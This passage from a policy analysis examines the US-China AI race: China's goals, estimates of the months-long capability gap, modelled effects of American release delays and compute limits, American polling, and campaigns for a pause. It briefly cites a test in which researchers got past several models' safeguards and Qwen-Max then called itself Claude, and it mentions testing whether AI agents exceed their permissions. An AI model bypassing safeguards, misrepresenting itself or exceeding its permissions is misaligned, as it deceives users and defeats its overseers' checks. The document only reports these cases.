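Ó hÉigeartaigh later called the idea of a race for a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He thinks it misrepresents China's aims and could bring about the race it describes. China's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It is mostly about spreading AI through industry to help the economy and cope with demographic problems. The five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions general AI, but only with a promise to "explore development paths" towards it. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government has also not pooled the country's computing power in one national project, which a serious attempt at AGI would probably require.

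Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, also told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. But he added that the country's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defence and attack. This fits China's 2019 defence white paper, which refers to "intelligent warfare", and the country's policy of military-civil fusion.

People who take the threat more seriously point to what Chinese organisations do. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as central to its strategic competition with the United States. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a better one, and American officials accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a huge scale without permission. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* cites a test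 in which Chinese academics got past several models' safeguards and asked what they were. Alibaba's Qwen-Max replied that it was Claude. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in restrictions on its Chinese rivals, says the party already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents and hack foreign governments.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A government can treat AI like electricity and still put it in missiles. Chinese companies can pursue AGI without being told to, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and Alibaba all say they want to build it. The policy documents are good evidence against a state-led race to build AGI, but much weaker evidence about the army or private developers. The Communist Party could also rewrite them if it changed its mind.

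American progress may have created one of the rivals that Americans fear. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes an unnamed source who says that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars.

### How far behind China is

Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, and it beat the best Anthropic and OpenAI models on one coding test. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 ranked third on an index of overall ability in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

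Ranks change with every launch, so researchers usually measure the gap in months. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score and measures how long ago the best American model reached the level of today's best Chinese model. In mid-December 2025, the top Chinese score was 145.3. The first American model to pass that level was OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.8 and was released on 16 April, so China was eight months behind. Since 2023 the gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4.

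The British government's AI Security Institute compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones on hacking ability alone. In its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks it did about as well as an American model from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. The institute had found gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025.

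Two other estimates are similar. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch's measure of hacking ability.

| What the estimate compares | Months behind |
|---|---|
| General ability, best Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average |
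| General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 |
| Hacking, two open-weight models, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The estimates differ because they cover different skills, models and dates. Epoch's average includes the wide gap of early 2024, and the British institute warns against generalizing its results beyond hacking. The gap also seems larger on long tasks than on short ones, although the institute treats its simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them.

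All four estimates leave out models that American companies have not released. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, has said the gap "may in fact be widening" for this reason, as quoted in eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

Chinese state media and others also cite a 2.7% gap between the two countries' best models. According to War on the Rocks, this is the difference in their scores on the Arena leaderboard, down from 17% in 2023. Converting it into months requires knowing how fast scores rise.

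The gap may have grown since the summer. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests it could reach nine months, and reports that the best public American model scored 65 on one index while the best Chinese one scored 47. Some of the difference in scores is due to a recent change in the index's methods.

### What would happen if American companies slowed down

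Many opponents of a slowdown assume that China would continue at its present speed and take the lead. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, concludes that the United States could slow down on its own without necessarily losing its lead, because much of China's speed comes from following American companies closely.

ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Distillation is one form. Chinese developers can also copy published techniques, buy training data more cheaply a few months later, or benefit from stolen secrets.

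To estimate how much drafting is worth, ChinaTalk uses work by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank:

1. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Going by past progress, this should give them a lead of about 13 months.
2. Distillation wins back about 6.5 months, which leaves China about 6.5 months behind, close to Epoch's average.
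3. If Chinese developers could not follow American ones, they would therefore be 13 to 14 months behind.

#### A six-month release delay

Suppose, as a simplified example, that an American developer finishes a model in month 0 and, as is currently the case, releases it immediately, and a Chinese developer matches it seven months later. The table shows the effect of delaying the release by six months, depending on how much time Chinese developers lose by having to wait for American models.

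| Case | American release | Chinese match | Gap between released models | China's gap behind the best finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | Month 0 | Month 7 | 7 months | 7 months |
| Delay, and China loses six months | Month 6 | Month 13 | 7 months | 13 months |
| Delay, and China loses three months | Month 6 | Month 10 | 4 months | 10 months |
| Delay, and China loses nothing | Month 6 | Month 7 | 1 month | 7 months |

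ChinaTalk's reasoning fits the second row, where customers see the same gap as before. Even in the last row, the United States keeps its real lead of seven months, because its developers keep improving their models internally. But because that work continues, a release delay does not slow the growth in capability, so it would not reassure anyone who fears an accident inside a laboratory.

The outcome in the last row would also leave companies less time to repair their defences. The British institute describes the gap as preparation time, in which companies can use the best closed models to make these repairs before anyone can download an equally good hacking tool. If China lost no time, a six-month delay would cut that period from seven months to one, unless developers gave defenders early access.

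#### Limits on computing power

A limit on computing power would shorten the American lead, though less than one might expect. If sixteen times as much computing power is worth 13 months, each of the four doublings is worth about three and a quarter months. Halving American computing power would therefore shorten the lead by about three months, before accounting for drafting.

| American computing power | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting always wins back 6.5 months | Lead if drafting wins back half |
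|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (16 times China's) | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Halved (8 times) | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| Cut to a quarter (4 times) | 6.5 months | 0 | 3.25 months |

The last column seems more realistic, since a follower has less to copy as it gets closer to the leader. But ChinaTalk's sources don't show which column is right, and if the other one is, a cut to a quarter could use up the whole lead.

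A permanent cap would be riskier than a single cut. If American computing power stayed the same while China's grew, each doubling of China's would shorten the lead before drafting by about another three months.

#### How far to trust the estimates

The estimate that the United States has 16 times China's computing power is uncertain, but the length of the American lead doesn't depend on it much. According to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, the United States has the equivalent of more than 30 million Nvidia H100 chips, while China has about one million at home and can rent almost another million abroad. The lead before drafting would be about 11 months with a tenfold advantage, 13 months with a sixteenfold advantage, and 16 months with a thirtyfold advantage.

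The 6.5-month estimate for distillation matters more, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes partly from DeepSeek's distillation experiments with its R1 model. It also has some support from a recent Business Times article, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in which an unnamed source says Z.ai's next flagship model is behind schedule partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's design.

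Better blocking of distillers would also weaken the case for release delays. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If that lasts, China will fall further behind even without release delays, and delaying a release will set it back less. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defences, and ChinaTalk notes that users can still see the steps a model takes while coding even if its reasoning is hidden.

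Chinese companies might also respond to an American slowdown by doing more original research. Zhang Yiming, who founded TikTok's owner ByteDance, has banned its AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. A Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that distillation would at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to overtake anyone. His argument suggests that China would not easily overtake a slower leader, but also that some Chinese companies are already preparing to work without a leader to follow. A pause of a few months would give them little time to make that change, though a slowdown of several years might give them enough.

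The rule that each doubling is worth about three months comes from a period when people did most of the research. If AI systems start doing most of it, the country with more computing power could extend its lead much faster, and a restriction on using AI for research might shrink the lead far more than these tables show. That would make an American government more reluctant to accept the restriction, even though it may reduce the danger more than any other.

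Washington could offset part of the loss by restricting China at the same time. Rented foreign data centres supply about a third of the computing power that China can use for its most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The six months in the title refer to a lead in computing power. By the three-month rule, losing that third would set China back about two months in capability. The Commerce Department's November rule could have that effect, but it is unclear whether officials will enforce it.

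### Why no lead feels large enough

Amodei accepts that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and wants that lead to be as large as possible. By that reasoning, a seven-month lead should allow a slowdown of several months. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Sacks treats a lead of six to nine months as a reason why "every month counts".

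Qian thinks the obstacle is mostly psychological. When tests show that China is behind, people point to some other advantage that might soon put it ahead. Qian says these arguments mistake ambitions for achievements and treat a few examples as typical. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and electricity can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. People also point to famous researchers who have gone home to run Chinese laboratories, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

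Some caution is still reasonable, because nobody knows exactly how large the lead is, and an official who expects AI to start improving itself might want several months in reserve. That official should be able to say how many months are enough, and agree to slow down once the country has them. Without a number, officials could postpone a slowdown forever by saying the country must get ahead first. The economist Jason Furman, interviewed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Who'll Win AI Race?*, does not think the race has a finish line.

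Forecasts of when Chinese AI will reach the frontier can also be too early. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025), the researcher Lennart Heim predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, and warned policymakers not to overreact when they did. On Epoch's index, Chinese models were still eight months behind at the end of the year.

### How the proposals look from Beijing

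Chinese state media treated Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold China back. China Daily called his proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who see no real difference between the executives who want to slow down and the politicians who refuse, because they say both want to keep China behind. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, said of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

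Ma is wrong that no company will slow down, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, but the suspicion has some basis. Amodei's plan combines slower American progress with tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, and he says openly that a larger lead is meant to give democracies room to slow down. The controls would make a slowdown easier to sell in Washington, because Americans may see them as what makes restraint safe. But they also make it harder to get China to join, because a Chinese reader can see a plan in which China gives up more than America does.

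Talk of a race has also made it harder for Chinese people to argue for more caution. In July 2025, a few days before an AI conference in Shanghai, the White House published its AI plan, which begins by declaring a race for "global dominance". Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at the conference said this line made it very difficult to argue for safety guardrails in China.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. In a July 2026 speech quoted in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Xi said that AI must always be "under human control". Chinese regulators were also considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, which would be a large change for companies that usually let anyone download their best models.

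The head of a cyberspace research institute at Fudan University warns in the Global Times that the language of arms control could be used to lock in America's advantage. But he suggests that both countries report AI incidents, test whether AI agents exceed their permissions, keep emergency channels open and maintain human control of critical systems. These measures would apply equally to both countries, and neither would have to admit that it was behind or give up a lead. They would not limit how fast either country trains its next model.

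## What the public wants, and whether messages change its mind

Polls find that most Americans want the United States to lead in AI, and that most say AI is developing too fast. Politicians can therefore cite public support for either racing China or slowing down. Many people hold both views. Pollsters seldom ask what people would give up for either goal, so this is harder to measure.

### How much Americans want to lead

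In June 2026, 43% of American adults said it was extremely or very important for their country to be the world leader in developing AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which surveyed 3,488 members of Pew's standing panel. Another 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. People aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to call it extremely or very important (56% to 26%), as were Republicans compared with Democrats (54% to 34%).

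RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) may have found much the same opinion as Pew, although the public it describes seems much more competitive. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 people to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10, and 72% gave it at least a 6, which is only mild agreement because 5 is the middle of the scale. Pew's figure rises to 77% if we add the "somewhat important" answers to the stronger ones. The most committed group in RAND's survey, 37%, answered 10.

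In September 2026, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked adults about several goals for government AI policy. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, close to Pew's 43%. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. About three quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

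Many Americans also think their country is behind. In Pew's survey, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% called the countries equal, and 33% were not sure. The best American models have been several months ahead of China's, but some people may have been thinking of robots or factories instead of models.

*People around the world see a winner on AI*, however, reports that just over half of the Americans polled by the British firm Public First saw the United States as the dominant AI superpower. The two polls asked different questions, since a country could have more money and chips but less advanced technology. Half of Pew's respondents also did not pick a country, so many people probably hold opinions weak enough for the wording to affect their answers.

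### When a question names a cost

Pew and RAND asked about leadership without mentioning any tradeoffs. Other pollsters have made people choose between two goals or told them about a policy's possible drawbacks. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters from May. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers 1,007 likely voters in June. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed by the polling firm Change Research in April wanted stricter rules, but does not give the percentage.

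| Source | What people had to weigh | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balara | Protecting the public, or promoting innovation | 80% to 19% |
| AI Policy Institute | Government safety review, or helping companies develop AI quickly | 69% to 19% |
| Swartz | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | Majority for stricter rules |
| AI Policy Institute | Shared safety standards with other countries, though China might go ahead without restrictions | 55% in favour, 26% against |
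| Balara | Coordinating with other countries, or acting independently | 51% to 49% |

Support for caution at home seems to hold even when people are told it could mean losing the lead. When the Change Research survey raised that possibility, more people wanted regulation than opposed it, even among Republicans. This is evidence against the claim by some politicians that voters would never accept the risk. But the loss was only hypothetical, and people might answer differently if China had actually moved ahead. The question also asked about rules, which can make a product safer without slowing anyone down.

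Support for working with other countries is weaker. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently, and six in ten Democrats preferred to coordinate. Neither that question nor the one about shared standards asked whether people would accept an agreement with China, which the United States and China would need in order to slow down together.

The AI Policy Institute favours regulation, so the wording of its poll questions matters. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the questions in full, reports that 84% agreed with a statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. People tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them, and few would want Congress to ignore a serious risk. The questions with two options are better evidence, partly because they state objections to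 regulation. The institute also recruited its sample from online panels that people choose to join. Fox News drew its sample at random from a voter file and found an even larger majority for protecting the public, so the general direction of the institute's results is probably right.

The institute's survey also shows how much support for a ban depends on the alternative. When people had to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative to the ban was mandatory safety measures, only 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the safety measures. At least two thirds of the people who chose the ban in the first case therefore dropped it in the second. Supporters of the bill to ban superintelligence and Amodei, who wants a slower pace under law, could each cite a majority from this survey.

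Groups with a financial interest also pay for polls. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a survey for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers whose jobs AI threatens. The survey found more support for guardrails and copyright protection than for leading China in technology. The result is believable because it agrees with the Associated Press poll, whose sponsors had no such interest, but the Associated Press poll is the better one for campaigners to quote.

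### Why people want to lead and slow down

In the AI Policy Institute's survey of likely voters, 69% preferred a focus on safety review to a focus on helping companies develop AI quickly. 71% put maintaining America's "strategic advantage" and keeping powerful AI from its enemies ahead of giving developers freedom to innovate. Since these figures add up to 140%, at least 40% must have given both answers.

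Other pollsters have found the same combination of views. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI down without stopping it, and that most also think the country must develop AI faster than China. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults in mid-September, a few days after Amodei called for a slower pace. In March 2025, Change Research found that majorities supported stricter rules at home, keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development.

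These opinions are compatible if the United States is ahead, because it could then use part of its lead to slow down, as Amodei proposes. But only 12% of Pew's respondents think the United States is ahead, so most people probably don't reach both opinions this way.

A simpler explanation is that people answer each question separately and think of different things. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to the Associated Press, fears self-driving lorries that run day and night. He could want those delayed and still want the American military to have better AI than China's. Someone else might object to chatbots that befriend children, or to a nearby data centre. People with any of these complaints could answer "too fast", and a law could deal with most of the complaints without slowing the race to build more capable models.

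People may also expect rules to restrain companies while the government protects the country's lead. In RAND's survey, people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND takes this as a sign that fear of Chinese leadership comes from general attitudes to China rather than from fears about AI. If so, a message about the dangers of AI would probably do little to reduce that fear.

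Young adults care least about leading the world in AI, but polls conflict on how concerned they are about it. In the Associated Press poll, people under 30 were more concerned than those aged 60 and over. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. People can enjoy using AI and still think it is moving too fast, which might explain part of the difference. The two polls also recruited people in different ways. A campaign could be wrong to assume that young people will support it.

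### Three messages about an arms race

Polls can show what people think, but to find out whether a message changes their minds, researchers need a survey experiment, in which chance decides who reads which message. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, report one about exactly this subject. They told 2,000 Americans that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. They then divided them at random into four groups of about 500:

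- The first group read nothing more.
- The second read a nationalist message that the United States should invest much more to stay ahead. It quoted a leaked memo from a National Security Council official who compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- The third read a warning that both countries might rush to use military AI they could not control, which could lead to accidents and even nuclear escalation. It ended with Elon Musk's prediction that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.
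- The fourth read the same warning with a different ending. The physicist Stephen Hawking said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but that researchers could also create it "for the good of the world".

Everyone then rated two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. The averages below are calculated from the tables in *Appendix B* of the same report and leave out people who answered "I don't know".

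| Message | Agree with military investment | Average score | Agree with cooperation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 0.62 | 49% | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 48% | 0.54 | 46% | 0.44 |
| Risks of an arms race | 46% | 0.43 | 50% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 50% | 0.61 | 51% | 0.60 |

With groups of this size, chance alone could easily produce a difference of about 0.16 between two averages. Only the risk warning had a larger effect, lowering average support for military investment by 0.19. It raised average support for cooperation with China by just 0.06, which could be due to chance.

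Zhang and Dafoe write that the warning reduced agreement with military investment "by 27%", but the share who agreed fell only from 49% to 46%, and the share who disagreed rose from 14% to 20%. The 27% is most likely a relative fall in the average score. The simple averages in the table fall by 31%, and a statistical adjustment might account for the difference. Either way, most people who read the warning gave the answer they would have given without it.

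There are also reasons to doubt that the warning caused even this small change. Zhang and Dafoe compared three messages on two statements, which makes six comparisons. Even if no message had any effect, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one comparison would look statistically significant at the 5% level. The common-humanity message contained the same warning but did not change support for military investment. Perhaps Musk's mention of a world war moved people, or Hawking's hopeful ending reassured them. The first result may also have been a fluke, and repeating the experiment would be the best way to find out.

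The nationalist message did not raise support for military investment either, which is surprising if race rhetoric is as powerful as its critics fear. But everyone in the experiment, including the group with no further message, had just read that an arms race was beginning, and may already have reacted to that. A fairer test would need a group that read nothing about a race.

### Why arming and cooperating did not seem opposed

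Respondents' opinions on military investment were almost unrelated to their opinions on cooperation. *Appendix C* of the report gives a correlation of −0.05 for all respondents, on a scale where −1 means the answers move in exactly opposite directions and 0 means they are unrelated. After the risk warning it was −0.12, which is still very weak. If people saw the two policies as alternatives, those who strongly favoured one would tend to reject the other, and the correlation would be more negative.

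The wording may partly explain this. The examples of cooperation were joint work between research laboratories and common safety standards, and a country can agree on safety standards while it spends more on its army. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties while keeping large arsenals. Some people may also believe that a strong country gets better terms in negotiations. People who tend to agree with whatever they read would also have agreed with both statements, which would hide some of the conflict that others saw.

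Voters can see the conflict once they think about the security dilemma, in which American military investment can make Chinese officials less willing to trust an offer to cooperate. None of the messages explained this, and Zhang and Dafoe suggest testing longer articles or videos that do. These would have to persuade people that military investment can reduce trust, which is harder than telling them that war is dangerous.

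On average, people in the survey gave a 48% chance that the United States and China could cooperate to make AI systems safe and aligned with human values, and a 40% chance that they could cooperate to prevent AI surveillance that violates privacy. A public this doubtful would probably need some evidence about China before it supported restraint, though these figures don't estimate how likely China is to hold back. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that by early 2026 only 5% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on relations between the two countries.

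### From one article to a campaign

Zhang and Dafoe questioned people right after they had read the article, so their results show only first reactions. A campaign needs an effect that lasts until an election or a vote in Congress, and many of the people it has to reach will not read the article. If a campaign got the risk warning to one voter in five and none of the effect faded, agreement with military investment would fall by about 0.7 percentage points across the country, too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

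Nobody in the experiment read both the nationalist message and the risk warning, but many people in an election campaign would. Polls that mention China come closer to a real debate because the question includes the objection. When the AI Policy Institute asked such a question, 55% still supported shared international standards. But the institute did not ask a comparable group the same question without the objection, so we can't tell whether the objection reduced support substantially or hardly at all.

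A better experiment would give some people only the warning, some only the objection and some both, and ask all of them again a few weeks later. It would also vary the speaker. Musk was best known for electric cars and rockets when Zhang and Dafoe quoted him, but he now has his own AI company, and readers might suspect his motives as Karpf suspects Amodei's.

The public has changed as well. In the Annenberg survey of 1,330 adults, 78% had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate it, including 53% of Republicans. A message that only urged these people to worry would repeat what most of them already thought. Explaining which rules would slow a race, or correcting their beliefs about who is ahead, might do more good.

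The belief that China is strong in AI is not new. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 53% rated China's AI research above average or the best in the world, while 46% of a separate group rated American research that highly. They recommended testing how accurate information about each country's abilities would affect opinion. A voter who learned that China was months behind might feel that their own country could be more cautious, or might want to protect a lead they had not known about.

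Chinese opinion matters too, and Zhang and Dafoe planned to ask people in China similar questions. Chinese citizens have less influence over their government than American voters do, so their answers would be a weaker guide to policy, but they could show American voters whether ordinary Chinese people share their worries.

### How much AI matters to voters

Voters who worry about AI can still choose a candidate for other reasons. *The Argument*, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

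25% of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and did rank AI that highly, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about one in eighteen ranked AI that highly. These figures are rough because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to have had little effect on whether voters treated AI as a political priority.

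Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks people treat the danger as theoretical until they see it in their own lives. He compares it with abortion, where polls did not show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. An AI disaster might have a similar effect. Other people may feel helpless. Theusch, the truck driver, said he had no way to control what happened with AI, and someone who thinks so has little reason to base a vote on it.

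In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% of respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue. This is a forecast about other people, so it does not mean that 74% plan to vote on AI themselves.

The midterm elections of November 2026 offer some evidence that AI had become a leading issue. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* gives the same total of 56% but describes the question as covering both AI and data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in important races, and notes that well-funded groups in favour of faster AI development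 struggled to win.

Voters could name many major factors, so 56% is less impressive than it sounds. CBS News (2026) reports that roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many named the cost of living. When voters had to pick their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) also says that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial one. A Marquette poll in Wisconsin before the election found strong opposition to data centres, but more concern about the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

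These results fit Jain's explanation, since people can see a data centre from the road. They also fit the low figure in his poll, because a question about the two most important issues leaves out any issue ranked third or lower. An issue in third place can still decide a close election, particularly when neither party has an advantage on it. The Associated Press poll found that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, which gives both a reason to compete for these voters.

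It is less clear that competing for these voters would slow the race. According to CBS News, people who think AI does more harm than good are more likely to oppose a data centre nearby, so some of the opposition reflects worries about AI itself. But people also object to the effects on the environment and on electricity bills. In the NBC poll, 76% of voters would oppose a new data centre in their own community, and a politician could satisfy many of them by having it built elsewhere. Analysts quoted in The Free Press Journal expect some projects to move to other states, where developers would still get their computing power.

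## The campaigns to educate the public and lawmakers

Campaigners who want to slow the race are asking politicians for a bigger sacrifice than moving a data centre, so they have to convince them that refusing would be even worse. Some groups try to turn voters against racing, while others brief lawmakers one at a time. Scientists from rival countries also meet to compare their views of the danger. Technology investors who want light regulation run their own campaign, which has far more money than any of the protest groups.

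### Turning voters against the race

In October 2025 Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon backed a ban on superintelligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). They signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which would keep the ban in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and "strong public buy-in". More than 70,000 people have signed it, including 5,000 through a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

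The institute wants to "create common knowledge" of how many prominent people oppose a rush to superintelligence. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. A senator who privately fears AI may keep quiet if she thinks she is alone. The campaigner Andrea Miotti points out in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the signatories also include Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The senator can therefore see that people in both parties share her concern. But signing requires no sacrifice, and signatories don't promise to vote against politicians who ignore the statement.

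PauseAI, a protest group founded in 2023, wants a pause on all advanced general-purpose AI, eventually under a binding treaty. Its *Theory of Change* argues that most people already want AI to slow down, and names the race between companies and countries as one reason there is still no pause. PauseAI therefore has to turn existing worry into pressure. In a fundraising post, the group argues that a movement must build strength before a crisis, because starting after it arrives will be too late.

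It has little money to do so. The post says the group's funds would run out in October 2026, and an undated plan by PauseAI includes a funding scenario of just €200,000. Its British branch, PauseAI UK, had secure funding only until June. The branch still brought hundreds of people to a march in London in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that about 300 had marched in February, compared with a few dozen the previous summer. Attendance has grown quickly but is still too small to threaten any MP's seat.

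Books and videos reach more people. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Readers who find the book convincing still have to decide what to do, and few have a chance to vote on a halt.

A group called Stop the AI Race instead asks the head of every major AI company to promise a pause "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same", according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). About 400 people joined the group's march in San Francisco in July 2026, twice as many as in March.

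In the prisoner's dilemma, where each side gets 2 if both race and 3 if both hold back, a company would lose nothing by making this promise. If its rival refused, both would race and get 2, as they would have anyway. If the rival also promised and both kept their word, each would get 3. The words "every" and "credibly" weaken the promise, because one company that refuses, in any country, releases all the others, and a pause that nobody can check is hard to believe. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when an interviewer asked him in January about a collective pause, but the companies have not responded to the group directly.

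### Finding sponsors for a law

Staff at ControlAI, a nonprofit that Miotti founded, meet lawmakers, tell them that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and ask for their public support. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) explains how this is supposed to end the race. Lawmakers who understand the danger would pass national bans, and their countries would then form a coalition strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban with inspections and sanctions, as governments have done with nuclear weapons.

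The organisation had fewer than 15 staff and described its budget as small, without giving a figure. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. In Canada and Germany, where it had one employee in each country, the number of lawmakers briefed rose from about 50 to more than 100 in two months. About 30,000 supporters in the United States and Britain also used its website tools to send lawmakers more than 160,000 messages, roughly five per supporter.

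ControlAI says about half of the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign, but the briefings may have persuaded fewer than that. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably more worried than those who ignore the invitation, and some might have supported the campaign after reading a letter. If 30% of those briefed would have done so, the meetings would have persuaded only 20%.

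The clearest result of this work is the UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). It would ban superintelligence and let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning anything that could contribute materially to building it. More than 70 MPs and peers, roughly one in twenty members of the two houses, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the ban. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, so Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes this one as unlikely to get much further than its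 second reading, scheduled for 13 November.

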